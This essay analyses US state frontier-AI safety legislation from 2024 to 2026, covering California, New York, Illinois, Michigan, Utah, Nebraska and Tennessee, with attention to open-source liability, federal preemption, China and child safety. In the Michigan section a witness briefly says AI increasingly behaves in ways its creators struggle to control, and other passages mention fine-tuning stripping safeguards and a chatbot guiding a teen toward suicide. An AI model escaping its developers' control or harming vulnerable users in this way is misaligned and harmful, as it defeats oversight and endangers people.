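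The witness's proposal to punish harmful uses got less of an answer. Wiener replied to the remark about algebra and went back to the safety evaluation. Bauer-Kahan noted that the witness also wanted to punish people who caused these harms, "maybe not on the front end", which was the real disagreement. Criminal law works tolerably well against fraud, where there are many offenders, the police catch some of them and courts can order repayment, but it works badly against someone who intends to kill thousands of people and may not expect to survive. Punishing only the user would usually come too late for the harms in SB 1047. The witness had the stronger argument for most other harms, but the bill did not cover those.

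Bennett addressed the question on the floor with his comparison to gun manufacturers. The comparison did not describe gun law well, but it showed that a legislature can both punish murder and regulate the product. He did not discuss modification. A gun maker loses control of a gun after selling it, much as a developer loses control of weights after publishing them, and the buyer may alter the gun.

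In 2025 California passed a law to stop dealers selling pistols whose design lets a buyer easily convert them to automatic fire. An AI developer whose safeguards a stranger can remove in an afternoon is in a similar position to the maker of such a pistol. But the gun maker can redesign the part that the converter attaches to, whereas in 2024 no AI developer knew how to build safeguards that reliably survived fine-tuning. The only dependable precaution for an open model with a dangerous capability was to withhold the weights, which is what opponents had said the bill would lead to.

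### What became of the objection

The later bills dropped most of the provisions that had drawn the open-source objection. SB 53 has no shutdown requirement and no ban on release. It penalizes developers up to $1 million per violation for their own conduct, such as failing to publish or follow a safety framework or making a false statement about risk. The law's definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to modify and copy, so a large company that publishes weights has to consider what strangers might do with them. But a stranger's crime does not by itself put the company in violation if the company follows its framework and reports honestly.

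New York first tried a different solution. The RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, kept a ban on deploying dangerous models but limited developers' responsibility for harm done by another person. That harm counted against the developer only if the developer's actions were a substantial factor in it, the other person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence of those actions, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. This was the most direct reply to the second premise in any of the bills. Opponents had said that developers should not be held responsible for what they could not foresee or stop, and New York largely adopted that position. Courts would have had to decide what was foreseeable, which is hard for a model that anyone can modify, but the 2026 amendments removed the ban before any court had to do so.

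The arguments changed along with the wording of the bills. In Albany, Jake Blumencranz's question about a crashed plane was partly about liability, and Bores, like Wiener, pointed to the common law. Wiener had cited it to show that his bill added little, while Bores said it covered the harms that his own bill left out. In 2024, the weather forecaster had wanted the law to punish users instead of developers. Brian Maher's question about a spreadsheet raised the opposite concern, that the law would punish a user.

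In California, the committee heard SB 53 again in September 2025 because the Assembly had substantially amended it since the July hearing, as Bauer-Kahan explained in the CalMatters transcript. At the September hearing, Diane Dixon asked whether criminals would obey such a law. Her doubt is a problem for the proposal to punish harmful uses, which depends on criminals fearing the law. It is less of a problem for rules about models, because a developer with a headquarters and a bank account is much easier to find than a criminal.

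In Illinois the dispute moved to audits. Ninia Linero objected to subjective auditors because, as in the 2024 complaint about liability, a company could be penalized under a standard it cannot predict. But this objection applies equally whether or not a company publishes its weights, so it is no longer about open source.

The objection therefore faded mainly because legislators dropped the provisions that prompted it. Nobody showed how a developer could control a model after publishing it, and the new laws face a milder version of the same problem. They rely on developers to report serious incidents, but developers receive no data from copies running on other people's computers. If someone uses such a copy to kill people, who pays is still a matter for ordinary tort law, which Wiener called unsettled.

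## Congress, other states and China

Tort law is mostly state law, so state courts would decide who pays for harm from an AI model even if no legislature had passed a frontier bill. Opponents of such bills argued that safety rules were different. They said that Congress should set them, that companies could not work under a different law in every state, and that limits on American developers would help rivals and criminals abroad.

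Supporters of the bills accepted much of this. Wiener and Bores both said they would prefer a federal law. They disagreed with opponents mainly about what a state should do while there isn't one.

### Waiting for Congress

At the June 2024 hearing on SB 1047, Jacqui Irwin asked whether a former Assembly colleague now in Congress, the Republican Jay Obernolte, was working on anything similar. According to the CalMatters transcript, Wiener had spoken to him, but the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, had announced a week earlier that he did not see any significant AI legislation moving forward. Wiener called a uniform federal law "the ideal approach". He said later that if Congress acted and preempted California, "then that's that".

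He had opened by saying that, apart from banning TikTok, Congress had not passed a significant technology law since the 1990s. That was an exaggeration, because Congress narrowed the legal immunity of websites that facilitate sex trafficking in 2018 and committed about $50 billion to the computer chip industry in 2022. Wiener made a more defensible claim in September 2025, when he told the committee that Congress had never passed "even a basic data privacy law". Congress has passed privacy laws for children and for medical records, but none for personal data in general.

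Joe Patterson, the Republican vice chair in 2024, shared some of this impatience. He thought something needed to happen and did not know whether Congress was "ever going to get around to it, frankly".

Ronak Daylami of the California Chamber of Commerce said that Congress was not the whole federal government, and that the federal government was already "acting in the space". Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked her which federal actions were enforceable. Bauer-Kahan knew of guidelines from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, but of nothing binding that would conflict with the bill. Daylami replied that the Chamber wanted to see the results of the federal work before deciding whether California needed to build on it. Wiener said that nothing enforceable was coming out of Washington. He added that he had modeled parts of SB 1047 on President Biden's executive order on AI, and that critics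 had promptly attacked him for it.

Wiener understated what the order did. Biden had used a defense production law to make developers of models above 10^26 operations report their training and safety test results to the Commerce Department. But President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, seven months after the hearing, so California could not have waited and built on it as Daylami had advised. Wiener was right to warn the committee that an executive order lacks the force of an act of Congress.

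In New York, Mary Beth Walsh asked Bores on the Assembly floor whether a federal solution would be preferable, and he agreed that it would. He told WXXI News (2025) that AI policy should "in many ways" be federal, but that "the feds are taking their time" and the states could experiment in the meantime.

Daniel Norber asked whether existing federal agencies could do the job, and the only reply was a joke about the party in charge of them. In June 2025, no federal agency had clear authority to make a developer test a model for catastrophic dangers before releasing it. The Commerce Department had a center that tested frontier models, but only by agreement with the companies.

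Jim Wood told the California Assembly that colleagues had been lobbied to wait for the federal government. He responded with the example of surprise medical bills, which patients get when an out-of-network doctor treats them at an in-network hospital. California's ban on these bills took effect in 2017, and the federal ban took effect in 2022.

The example supports Wood on timing, since waiting would have delayed patients' protection by five years. However, federal law stops states from regulating health plans that employers fund themselves, so millions of Californians had no protection until Congress acted. A frontier AI law doesn't have that gap, because it can apply to any developer that does business in the state. But the surprise billing example suggests that a state can be right to act first and still need Congress to fill the gaps in its law.

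Congressional inaction also does not show that a state can do the work. Irwin, who had worked on cybersecurity, warned Wiener that it was "very, very difficult" to hire people with the expertise his proposed Frontier Model Division would need. Wiener answered that government had to be willing to pay the necessary salaries. Higher salaries would solve only part of the problem. The federal government employs the country's weapons scientists and holds the classified information that helps in judging whether a model's answer about a pathogen is dangerous, and a state office with good engineers could still lack access to that information.

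This seems a better reason for federal regulation than any that opponents gave at the hearing. It is a stronger objection to SB 1047 than to the laws now in force, because SB 1047's proposed division would have issued guidance and standards. Under SB 53, the state's emergency office mainly receives reports, which takes less expertise than deciding what a safe model is.

The events of 2025 make it hard for opponents to argue that Congress deliberately left AI alone. That spring, Republicans in the US House approved a bill with a ten-year ban on most state regulation of AI. Pluribus News' *N.Y. lawmakers make final push for AI regulations* reported that State Senator Kristen Gonzalez and more than 50 other New York legislators wrote to the speaker of the House to oppose the ban. In July the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, so Congress had a chance to stop the states and chose not to. The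 vote wasn't an endorsement of frontier bills, since many senators were thinking about children's safety or musicians' rights.

### Three states and one text

Bores defends state experiments, but these are useful only if they differ, so opponents can object that companies will face a patchwork of laws. Daylami told the 2024 hearing that "differing standards" were one of the Chamber's worries. Norber asked Bores whether other states were agreeing to this type of legislation. In June 2025, no state had yet enacted a comparable law.

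The burden of a patchwork depends on how the laws differ. Illinois gives a developer 72 hours to report a safety incident, or 24 if someone is at risk of death or serious injury. California generally allows 15 days, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent. A company that always meets the shorter deadline satisfies both states. No frontier law requires a company to publish what another state makes it keep secret, a conflict that would make it impossible to comply with both. Most of the burden comes from small differences in definitions and forms, which lawyers have to check.

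The differences were larger in 2025. California's heavier duties depended on a company's revenue, while New York's depended on its spending on computing, so a company could be covered by one and not the other. On the day Newsom signed SB 53, Gounardes and Bores's *California Shows Commonsense AI Safeguards are Possible. Now, New York Must Act* (2025) described the RAISE Act as "like California's new law". The two still differed, because the New York bill banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. Ten weeks later Governor Hochul proposed replacing the bill's text with language almost identical to SB 53, according to people who had seen her draft (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*, 2025).

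California had already accepted the patchwork argument against local rules. SB 53 bars cities and counties from adopting new rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. It also lets the state accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting in place of its own, so Wiener could reasonably say that his law left room for the federal standard he claimed to want.

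Illinois lawmakers used the demand for uniformity as a reason to pass another state law. Schweikert reported that, urged by industry lobbyists, they wanted SB 315 to help set a "de facto" national standard. If several large states adopt nearly the same text, a developer can write one safety framework and use it everywhere. Each additional state that copies the text adds little to the developer's costs, and people in states without such a law get much of the benefit.

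The large developers liked this reasoning. *Behind the scenes of Illinois' AI regulatory negotiations* (Moore, 2026) quotes Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, who said the country should ultimately have national standards. Without federal action, she said, laws like those in Illinois, California and New York were "helping to create a de facto nationwide approach". Anthropic's lobbyist told a Senate committee that the company supported the bill.

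Two years earlier OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 partly because it wanted federal rules instead of a patchwork of state laws. In 2026 it still said it preferred federal rules, but SB 315 required less than SB 1047, and two large states already had similar laws. A company that must comply in California and New York loses little by supporting a similar law in a third state. It may also benefit, because Illinois might otherwise have written different rules of its own.

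Daniel Didech's House bill, HB 4705, would also have required large AI companies to write child protection plans for chatbots that minors were likely to use, and to report safety incidents involving children to the attorney general. Mary Edly-Allen sponsored a Senate version before she moved to SB 315. She told Moore that she switched because of "recommendations and red lines" that emerged in the negotiations. Anthropic had supported the stricter plan, so the industry was not united. Still, the episode suggests that legislators who promise to match other states have less freedom to add protections their own voters may want.

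Illinois did add one requirement, a yearly outside audit, which weakened the agreement with industry. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network said in committee that the change "violates the principle" behind the original effort, which was to have "three states all following the same framework" in the first year of frontier legislation. Ninia Linero's complaint about subjective auditors also rested on the lack of national standards.

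Kudon was right that the audit requirement made the three laws less alike, but it didn't make them conflict. A developer that hires an auditor for Illinois breaks no rule in California or New York, and OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill with the audit in it. His objection is stronger as a prediction. If Illinois can add an audit, other states can add their own requirements, and after a few years the laws could share little of their text.

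Another problem, which the witnesses did not raise, is that the strictest large state can in effect write part of the national standard, while voters in Nebraska have no say in it. A developer normally has one safety framework for the whole country, so an audit done for Illinois examines practices that affect everyone. Supporters can answer that Congress is free to replace the arrangement. They can also answer that Nebraskans lose nothing, but that is true only while the added duties are inexpensive and useful.

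### The executive order

Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on December 11, 2025, the day Axios reported Hochul's rewrite. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the ones it found too burdensome. It also threatened states with the loss of some federal broadband money and called for a proposal for a national law.

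The order did not cancel any state law. Congress can preempt a state law, and in some cases an agency can too, using powers Congress has given it, but a president can't do so just by disapproving of the law. At the June 2024 hearing, Wiener mentioned his 2018 net neutrality law, which requires internet providers to treat all traffic equally. The first Trump administration sued to block that law on the day California's governor signed it. California won in the courts, partly because the federal regulator had given up its authority over the subject and so could not stop a state from regulating it. That case doesn't settle what would happen to SB 53, but it is an encouraging precedent for a state that acts where the federal government has chosen not to.

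The order gave opponents in Illinois a new authority to cite, but lawmakers used it to support their own case. Schweikert reported that they acknowledged that there had been no federal movement on AI safety and gave this as their reason for going ahead. They could make this argument because the order discouraged state rules without setting a safety rule in their place. By May 2026 Trump had also floated a second order, which would direct developers on how to report powerful models to federal officials. That weakened the objection to state reporting duties, since the federal government was considering something similar.

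The order may have influenced drafting more than speeches. Jennifer Gong-Gershowitz, who led the Illinois House Democrats' working group on AI, told Moore that whatever the state did would receive "intense scrutiny" from the federal level and from stakeholders, so legislators had to make sure the laws were enforceable. A text that two other states had already enacted was a cautious choice, because Illinois would not be the only state with such a law if the Justice Department sued. Federal pressure was harder on Republicans who sponsored frontier bills, because it came from their own party's president.

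SB 315 still became law, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act within weeks of the order. The order's complaint about a patchwork of state laws applied least to these laws, which were unusually similar for state legislation.

### Actors who ignore the law

At the SB 53 hearing in September 2025, Diane Dixon asked whether the "nefarious element" of humanity would "even care about following the law". Her question could apply to a criminal who uses a law-abiding company's model, or to a developer who ignores the law and builds a dangerous one.

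Wiener had a good answer to the point about criminals. According to CalMatters, he said developers can design models so that people are less able to use them "for terrible purposes". The law can therefore work even if a terrorist ignores it, as long as the company obeys it and its safeguards hold. SB 53 lets the company choose its safeguards, however, so his answer describes what a developer can do more than what the law requires.

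His answer about rogue developers was weaker. He conceded that someone could always "go rogue" and build a model without following the law, and said this was true "in all aspects of life and all aspects of law". That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a law is useless unless everybody obeys it. He added that the bill would cover the large models that the large laboratories were known to be creating. The gap was tolerable in 2025 because training a model with more than 10^26 operations cost far more than most criminal groups could spend, but it will grow as computing gets cheaper.

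Bauer-Kahan returned to Dixon's question at the end of the hearing. She agreed that bad actors "are not going to raise their hand and tell us who they are", but said whistleblower protections would let well-meaning people inside a company come forward. Such protections could help when a company hides a danger from the public, but they would do little about a laboratory abroad, whose employees could not count on a California court to protect them. Even in California, SB 53's main protections cover employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, a narrower group than the "individuals in these companies" she described.

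Patterson asked more precisely how California's law would apply to "actors not in California" who "may not even do business in California". Wiener repeated that doing business in the state triggered the law, and said the large developers were all doing so "as far as I know". His answer covered a Texas company that sells to Californians, but not actors who do no business in California. The law would not reach them, and in most cases a federal law would not either. A foreign group with no customers, staff or bank account in the United States is a problem for diplomacy, export controls and intelligence agencies, so this gap is a poor reason to prefer Congress to a state.

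### China

State legislators made surprisingly little use of the argument that rules at home will hand China the lead in AI. The argument extends Patterson's question and is among the most familiar in the national debate over AI regulation. Nobody mentioned China in the discussion of SB 1047 on June 18, 2024, or at the SB 53 hearing on September 11, 2025, although Dixon and Patterson both asked about dangerous people elsewhere in the world. Steve Bennett did not include China when he listed the opponents' objections on the Assembly floor.

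A witness, Ion Stoica, brought up China at the Judiciary Committee's hearing on SB 1047 in July 2024, but he was talking about Chinese doctoral students who might go home. The following month, Gillmore (2024) reported in *California Bill to Regulate Artificial Intelligence Heats up AI Debate* that some groups feared the bill "could jeopardize state and national security", without naming the groups or a foreign rival. Opponents of the bill therefore raised security concerns, but not necessarily about a race with China.

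Explicit arguments about competition with China came mostly from national politics. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, a leading supporter of the ten-year ban on state laws, argued in 2025 that the United States would beat China by innovating faster, and that European-style regulation would hinder this. In his December order, Trump described the country as in a race with adversaries. Leading the Future, a political committee whose funders include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, was among the pro-AI groups that Axios described as targeting Bores. When he ran for Congress, the committee's leaders said that laws like the RAISE Act would give China an opportunity to win.

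It makes sense that the argument about China was more common in Congress, whose members vote on defense and trade. A member of the California Assembly is more likely to worry about a company moving to Texas. State legislators may still have heard about China in private, where much of the lobbying took place.

The argument about competition with China counts against a state bill only if the American lead matters for security, the bill would slow American developers enough to endanger that lead, and Chinese developers would not face a comparable delay. Supporters of frontier AI bills can accept the first condition, because someone who believes that AI could help a person make a biological weapon has good reason to care which governments control the best models.

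The size of the delay is much more doubtful. Chris Painter estimated that testing took less than ten weeks. If American companies were six months ahead and tests delayed every new model by six weeks, their lead would shrink by a quarter. But it would shrink only once, unless developers also stopped training the next model while they tested the last. The leading companies were already running such tests, so the law would cause only part of the six-week delay. SB 53 and SB 315 set no waiting period, and a developer can prepare most of the required documents while it finishes the model.

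Chinese developers also have rules to follow. Since 2023 the Chinese government has required companies to pass a security assessment and register before they offer many kinds of chatbot to the public. Those rules are largely about political content, so they don't replace tests of weapons knowledge, but complying with them takes time. According to Wiener, a Chinese company that did business in California and trained a model above the threshold would have the same duties under the law as an American one. The state might have trouble collecting a fine from it, however.

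The argument was stronger against SB 1047 because of open-source models. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models. If American companies had stopped publishing theirs for fear of liability, researchers and start-ups around the world would have had more reason to build on Chinese models, even if the bill had caused no delays. The later laws dropped the ban on release and largely removed this concern.

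The bills also include security provisions that could help protect the US lead over China. SB 1047 required developers to protect covered models against theft, and SB 53 makes large developers describe how they secure the weights of unreleased models. A foreign government that stole those weights would get the results of a training run worth hundreds of millions of dollars without having to catch up on its own. Anyone who opposes a frontier bill because of China should want at least its security provisions to be stricter.

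## How Republican sponsors make the case

Republicans sponsored frontier AI bills in Michigan in 2025 and in Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee in 2026. None of the four has become law. Comparing them with the bills in California, New York and Illinois, which Democrats sponsored, can help show whether sponsors say "guardrails" and "light touch" because of their party or because any sponsor has to reassure colleagues. The sponsors in Utah and Nebraska reassured colleagues in much the same words as Wiener and Bores. They and Tennessee's Senate sponsor talked mainly about children, though their bills also covered weapons and cyberattacks.

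Only Nebraska provides a verbatim transcript of the hearing. For the other three states, the sponsors' and witnesses' words come mostly from journalists, who favor the most quotable lines.

| Bill and sponsor | Duties on catastrophic risk | Duties on children | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan HB 4668 (Lightner), 2025 | Safety protocol, outside audits | None | Still in committee in March 2026 |
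| Utah HB 286 (Fiefia), 2026 | Public safety plan, risk summaries, incident reports | Child protection plan for large chatbots | Died in the House without a floor vote |
| Nebraska LB 1083 (Storer), 2026 | Similar to Utah's | Similar to Utah's | Committee replaced the whole text; bill died in April 2026 |
| Tennessee HB 1898 / SB 2171 (Zachary, Yager), 2026 | Public safety plan, later cut from the Senate bill | Child safety plan | House 94–0; Senate bill died |

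### Utah: a teenager and a safety plan

Doug Fiefia, a Republican from Herriman and a former sales manager at Google, presented HB 286 to a Utah House committee on January 27, 2026. As Cabrera (2026) reported in *Utah bill requires AI companies to share safety plans for children*, he told members about Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after ChatGPT gave him guidance. Fiefia said OpenAI had rushed out a new version to keep up with a rival, putting "speed and market pressure ahead of safety", and that "a teenager paid the price".

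This is Bores's argument about a race to the bottom, but it includes a victim. It also fits the bill's text better than Wiener's remark about suicide fit SB 53. Under the committee-approved version of the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), a "child safety incident" occurs when a chatbot recklessly causes a minor's death or severe emotional distress. The developer would have had to report the incident within 15 days, even if there was only one victim.

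It is less clear whether the bill would have saved Raine. Like the RAISE Act, it set no minimum testing period. But it required large developers to follow the child protection plans they published, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. That requirement would matter if a company had broken its own rules to meet a launch date. A witness in Nebraska said court filings suggested this had happened with the model Raine used.

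The other half of HB 286 closely follows California's definition of catastrophic risk, including its thresholds. It is slightly broader on weapons because it covers "assistance" in making one, while California requires expert-level help. Raine's death is not evidence for these provisions. Fiefia's press release, which Utah Policy published as *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*, referred to "the most severe risks" from advanced AI, but he doesn't mention weapons or cyberattacks in Cabrera's account of the hearing. He asked companies to "tell us how you're going to keep our kids safe" and then to do the same for the public.

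The supporting witnesses had similar priorities. The Utah Legislature's *Minutes of the House Economic Development and Workforce Services Standing Committee* (2026) list seven people who spoke in favor during public comment. Six came from groups or businesses concerned with parents, schools or children's use of technology, such as Utah Parents United and Smartphone Free Childhood US. Fiefia also brought the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, who told members that the only principle guiding the industry was "making money".

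Fiefia answered colleagues who worried that the bill went too far by listing what it left out: "No content mandates, no government pre-approval, no micromanaging algorithms." He had already removed a mandatory outside audit. Wiener had defended SB 1047 with the same kind of list, but Fiefia went further and said his bill "doesn't touch development". This claim mattered in Utah because Republican leaders there would not accept regulation of development. It is true in the sense that the bill didn't prescribe how to build a model, but the bill did require large developers to secure the weights of unreleased models and to report every three months on the risks of models they used only internally.

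Andrew Wood of TechNet told the committee that HB 286 went "well beyond" California and New York and wrongly combined child safety with "highly technical frontier model safety requirements". The two risks do call for different tests, because a chatbot's danger to a lonely teenager depends heavily on product choices such as memory, personality and age checks, while its usefulness to someone making a weapon depends more on what the underlying model knows. The bill partly met Wood's objection by requiring a separate plan for each risk. Fiefia conceded that the child protection plan was the more restrictive part and that other states didn't require one. The committee approved the bill 8–0, with two members absent.

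### Michigan: catastrophe without children

Sarah Lightner, a Republican from Springport, had introduced HB 4668 seven months earlier. The stated purpose of the Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4668* (2025) is to manage "critical risks of foundation models", and the bill has no child protection plan. According to Gander Newsroom, a critical risk meant death or serious harm for more than 100 people, or more than $100 million in damage. The damage threshold is a tenth of California's. The bill covered companies that spent more than $100 million a year on developing foundation models and at least $5 million on a single model.

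HB 4668 also required outside audits, which made it closer to SB 1047 than to the lighter bills that followed. Lightner paired it with HB 4667, which created felonies and mandatory prison sentences for criminal uses of AI. Opponents of SB 1047 in California had presented punishing people who misuse AI as the alternative to regulating developers, but Lightner proposed to do both.

The best-reported arguments for the Michigan bill came from outside witnesses, so Michigan is a poor source for a Republican sponsor's own words. *What Guardrails Are Needed For AI*, published by MIRS, quotes Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project, the nonprofit that also worked on the Illinois bill. He said AI "increasingly behaves in ways that its creators struggle to control" and that many experts expected to be in "a much scarier place" within a year. The other witness, Daniel Kroth, worked for a research center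 on AI risk and stressed that he was a native Michigander.

The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, predicted that Lightner's bills would drive AI development out of the state, "likely to China or other Asian economies". The China argument is rare in state debates, and it is unpersuasive here because no leading frontier developer has its headquarters in Michigan and a company that wanted to leave could move to another state, such as Ohio.

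Bloomberg Government's *Michigan Bipartisan Bill to Restrict Advanced AI Faces Gridlock* (2025) reported that Lightner's bill had support from both parties but faced gridlock. The Judiciary Committee approved it without changes that September, and the House sent it to committee again the next day. LegiList's *HB 4668* (2025) listed it as still in committee in March 2026.

In Michigan, a Republican proposed a frontier AI bill that dealt only with catastrophic risk. Two events then made child safety more attractive to sponsors. Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, and in December Trump's executive order exempted child safety from the federal preemption it proposed. A bill that covered both catastrophic risk and child safety let sponsors tell a more moving story and seemed to have some protection from preemption.

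### Nebraska: the fullest record

Tanya Storer, a Republican in Nebraska's officially nonpartisan legislature, introduced LB 1083 with Carolyn Bosn. At the bill's hearing on February 9, 2026, Storer began with two teenage suicides, one in Florida and one in California (Nebraska Legislature, *Banking, Commerce and Insurance Committee*, 2026). She moved on to delusional users, sexualized images of children and step-by-step guidance for making dangerous weapons, then accused China's ruling party of using American AI in automated attacks on the United States. She told the committee that all of these were "documented incidents, not hypothetical future scenarios".

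Storer had better evidence than Wiener had in 2024, though she exaggerated it slightly. Anthropic had attributed the cyberattacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group, and the targets were not all American. None of her examples came near the casualty threshold for a catastrophe. Unlike the national politicians who warn about losing a race with China, she described China as exploiting American models, which is a reason to ask more of the companies that make them.

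She also argued that child safety and catastrophic risk belonged in one bill. "These are not separate problems," she said, because the systems that might pose catastrophic risks also power the chatbots children use. She said that nobody fully understood those systems, often not even the companies that built them, and that "we cannot manage what we cannot see". This is a weak argument that the dangers are connected, since a model that harms a teenager may be useless to a terrorist. It is a better argument for a shared remedy, because if the public can't tell how a company handles either risk, requiring it to publish its plans helps with both.

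Her reassurances were similar to those heard in the California legislature. She said the bill took a "light-touch transparency approach", asked for "common sense", and applied only to frontier developers with revenues of $500 million or more. Companies had to write down their plans, publish them and report incidents. She summed up these requirements with "That's it", much as Steve Bennett had told the California Assembly "that's all".

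Doris, who had helped develop the bill, argued for it in a way that suited a conservative committee. He said that because governments were "not always the best place" to write technical requirements, companies should write their own safety standards and the state should hold them to those standards. Mike Jacobson, the chairman, thanked him for tactfully making the point that "the government's not smart enough to really figure this out". Doris and Jacobson justified the lack of detailed rules by their low opinion of government, whereas Wiener had presented it as a concession to industry.

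Seven witnesses supported the bill, but only Doris mentioned bioweapons or major cyberattacks. Michele Neily, a retired FBI agent and a leader of Mothers Against Media Addiction, described drug cases in which she had seen young people dead from fentanyl that traffickers sold through social media. She said the government had imprisoned some of the traffickers but "could do nothing about the platforms". She concluded from her experience with companies that had obstructed her investigations that a state which fails to build in accountability at the start spends years catching up. Wiener makes a similar argument about regulating too late.

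Family and faith groups emphasized child protection and parental authority. Nate Grasz of the Nebraska Family Alliance complained of systems that "ignore parental authority". Marion Miner of the Nebraska Catholic Conference called both parts of the bill important but said the conference was there "primarily for the child protection component". He warned that chatbots offered children "the mirage of relationship". Bebe Strnad of the state attorney general's office, which also supported the bill, said that winning the AI race was critical to American security, "but our kids cannot be the collateral damage".

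Two opponents sent letters, but none testified in person. Senators asked about the cost, the banks' worries over customer-service chatbots, and a fund the bill would create, but not about catastrophic risk. Storer expected most of the fund's money to go to young people's mental health.

The committee then removed it, voting 7–0 to advance the bill with an amendment that replaced the entire text with another senator's bill on humanlike chatbots, according to the Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement LB1083* (2026). The statement gives no reason. Dislike of regulation is unlikely, because the new text was stricter in several ways. It barred minors from humanlike AI features, required age verification and let parents sue for up to $10,000 per incident. Storer had made LB 1083 her priority bill for the session, but the legislature postponed it indefinitely on April 17, according to LegiScan's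 *NE LB1083* (2026).

### "An unfixable bill"

Storer told her committee that Trump's order was meant to challenge only "unconstitutional or onerous state laws", and that her bill could align with federal standards. Three days later, the White House wrote in a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), that it was "categorically opposed" to Utah's very similar bill, calling it "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda".

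Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the memo went to Kirk Cullimore Jr., the Republican majority leader of the Utah Senate. Fiefia told NPR (2026) that the memo was all the explanation he got. A White House official, speaking anonymously, said the administration had never told a state it could not pass child safety laws. Both statements may be accurate, since HB 286 was only partly a child safety law. But Fiefia could not learn from a one-sentence memo which part of the bill was the problem. According to Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for*, a commentary that favored the bill, officials told him no change would make it acceptable.

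Mike Schultz, the Republican speaker of the Utah House, came closest to giving a reason. He told reporters he could understand the administration's concerns about states "telling the federal government around what to do on national security", as Cabrera reported in *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations advance* (2026). The text of HB 286 doesn't support that description. It placed duties on companies, left lawful federal activity out of its definition of catastrophic risk, and let developers redact published documents to protect national security. It also allowed the state to accept equivalent federal reporting rules in place of its own. Schultz would have had a stronger argument if he had said that the federal government specializes in judging weapons risks.

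House leaders set HB 286 aside on the floor, a step Utah calls circling. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) says the bill died in the Senate, but the action log kept by the Better Utah Institute, an advocacy group, shows that it never left the House. Fiefia's separate bill on companion chatbots kept moving, with Schultz's support. That bill was more prescriptive than HB 286, since it required hourly reminders to minors that they were not talking to a person and banned content promoting suicide. Utah's leaders were willing to regulate what chatbots told children but hesitated to require developers to publish plans for catastrophes.

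Other Republicans objected to the pressure. According to the law firm Mintz (2026), a group of Republican state lawmakers wrote that they were "deeply concerned" by officials who pressed states to abandon bills on AI risks. KUER reported in *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026) that Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, said states should lead on AI policy. A Missouri Republican who had heard that his state might lose federal funds told The Daily Signal, in *SCOOP*, that the threat "makes me want to push back even harder" and that protecting people was "why I was elected". He treated state action as his job whatever the federal government did, whereas Wiener and Bores had presented it as second best while Congress did nothing.

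Sponsoring HB 286 did Fiefia no obvious political harm. In June he beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary with 69.5 percent of the vote. Many things affect a primary, so the result doesn't show that voters wanted the bill, but it does suggest that a Republican could survive White House opposition on this subject. In September, Cox asked Congress for whistleblower protection and mandatory safety reports, two of the main duties in Fiefia's bill. At the time, Trump was calling concerns about AI a "HOAX", as Gehrke (2026) reported in *As Trump bashes AI guardrails, Utah governor calls for whistleblower protection*.

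### Tennessee: the sponsor gives way

In Tennessee, the sponsor accepted the White House's terms. Ken Yager, a Republican senator, and Jason Zachary, the deputy speaker of the House, had introduced the Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act. Zachary told a House committee that the bill had two targets, catastrophic risk and child safety, according to Citizen Portal's *Tennessee committee advances AI‑safety bill requiring disclosures, AG reporting for major models*, a machine-written summary of the meeting. Yager told the Senate Judiciary Committee on March 24 that the bill was "dear to my heart, it protects children", and described what had happened to families whose children used companion chatbots.

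Two weeks later, Yager backed an amendment that removed the rules for frontier models, as MultiState reported in *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws*. "The White House called this morning about the bill," he said, and he offered the change "at the suggestion of the White House". The Daily Signal says this happened on the Senate floor, but MultiState says it happened in the commerce committee. The committee advanced the narrower bill 6–3, according to a second machine-written summary, Citizen Portal's *Committee narrows AI bill to child‑safety reporting and transparency* (2026).

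Yager's earlier speech had made the change easy, because he had asked senators to vote for the bill to protect children and could still make that argument after the amendment. A sponsor who had talked mostly about bioweapons would have had to explain why they no longer mattered.

The trade group NetChoice (2026) had opposed the Senate bill, arguing in part that forcing companies to produce safety plans and disclosures raised "serious First Amendment concerns", an objection that was rare in the other states. This is awkward for sponsors who describe their bills as mere transparency, because the objection is to mandatory disclosure itself. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they handled categories such as hate speech. A plan for testing a model's knowledge of pathogens is more factual and less political than those reports,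 so requiring one might fare better in court. NetChoice also complained that the burden would fall hardest on start-ups, but that didn't fit the frontier provisions. StateScoop's *AI safety bill advancing in Tennessee was narrowed after White House feedback* (2026) gives their threshold as $500 million in revenue.

The House passed its version 94–0 on April 16, after adopting three amendments, according to LegiScan's *TN HB1898* (2026). The Senate had sent its own version back to committee the day before, so House members could vote for the bill knowing that it would probably not become law. BillTrack50's *TN SB2171* (2026) lists the Senate bill as dead on April 24.

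### The advocates behind the bills

The bills in Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee resemble one another because the same two groups, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, worked for them. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026) treats the groups' involvement as a reason for conservatives to be suspicious, and reports that they spent nearly $50,000 on lobbying in Nebraska in under three months. Encode also gave $10,000 to Fiefia's campaign days before he introduced HB 286. Both groups have ties to Democratic donors and say they work with either party.

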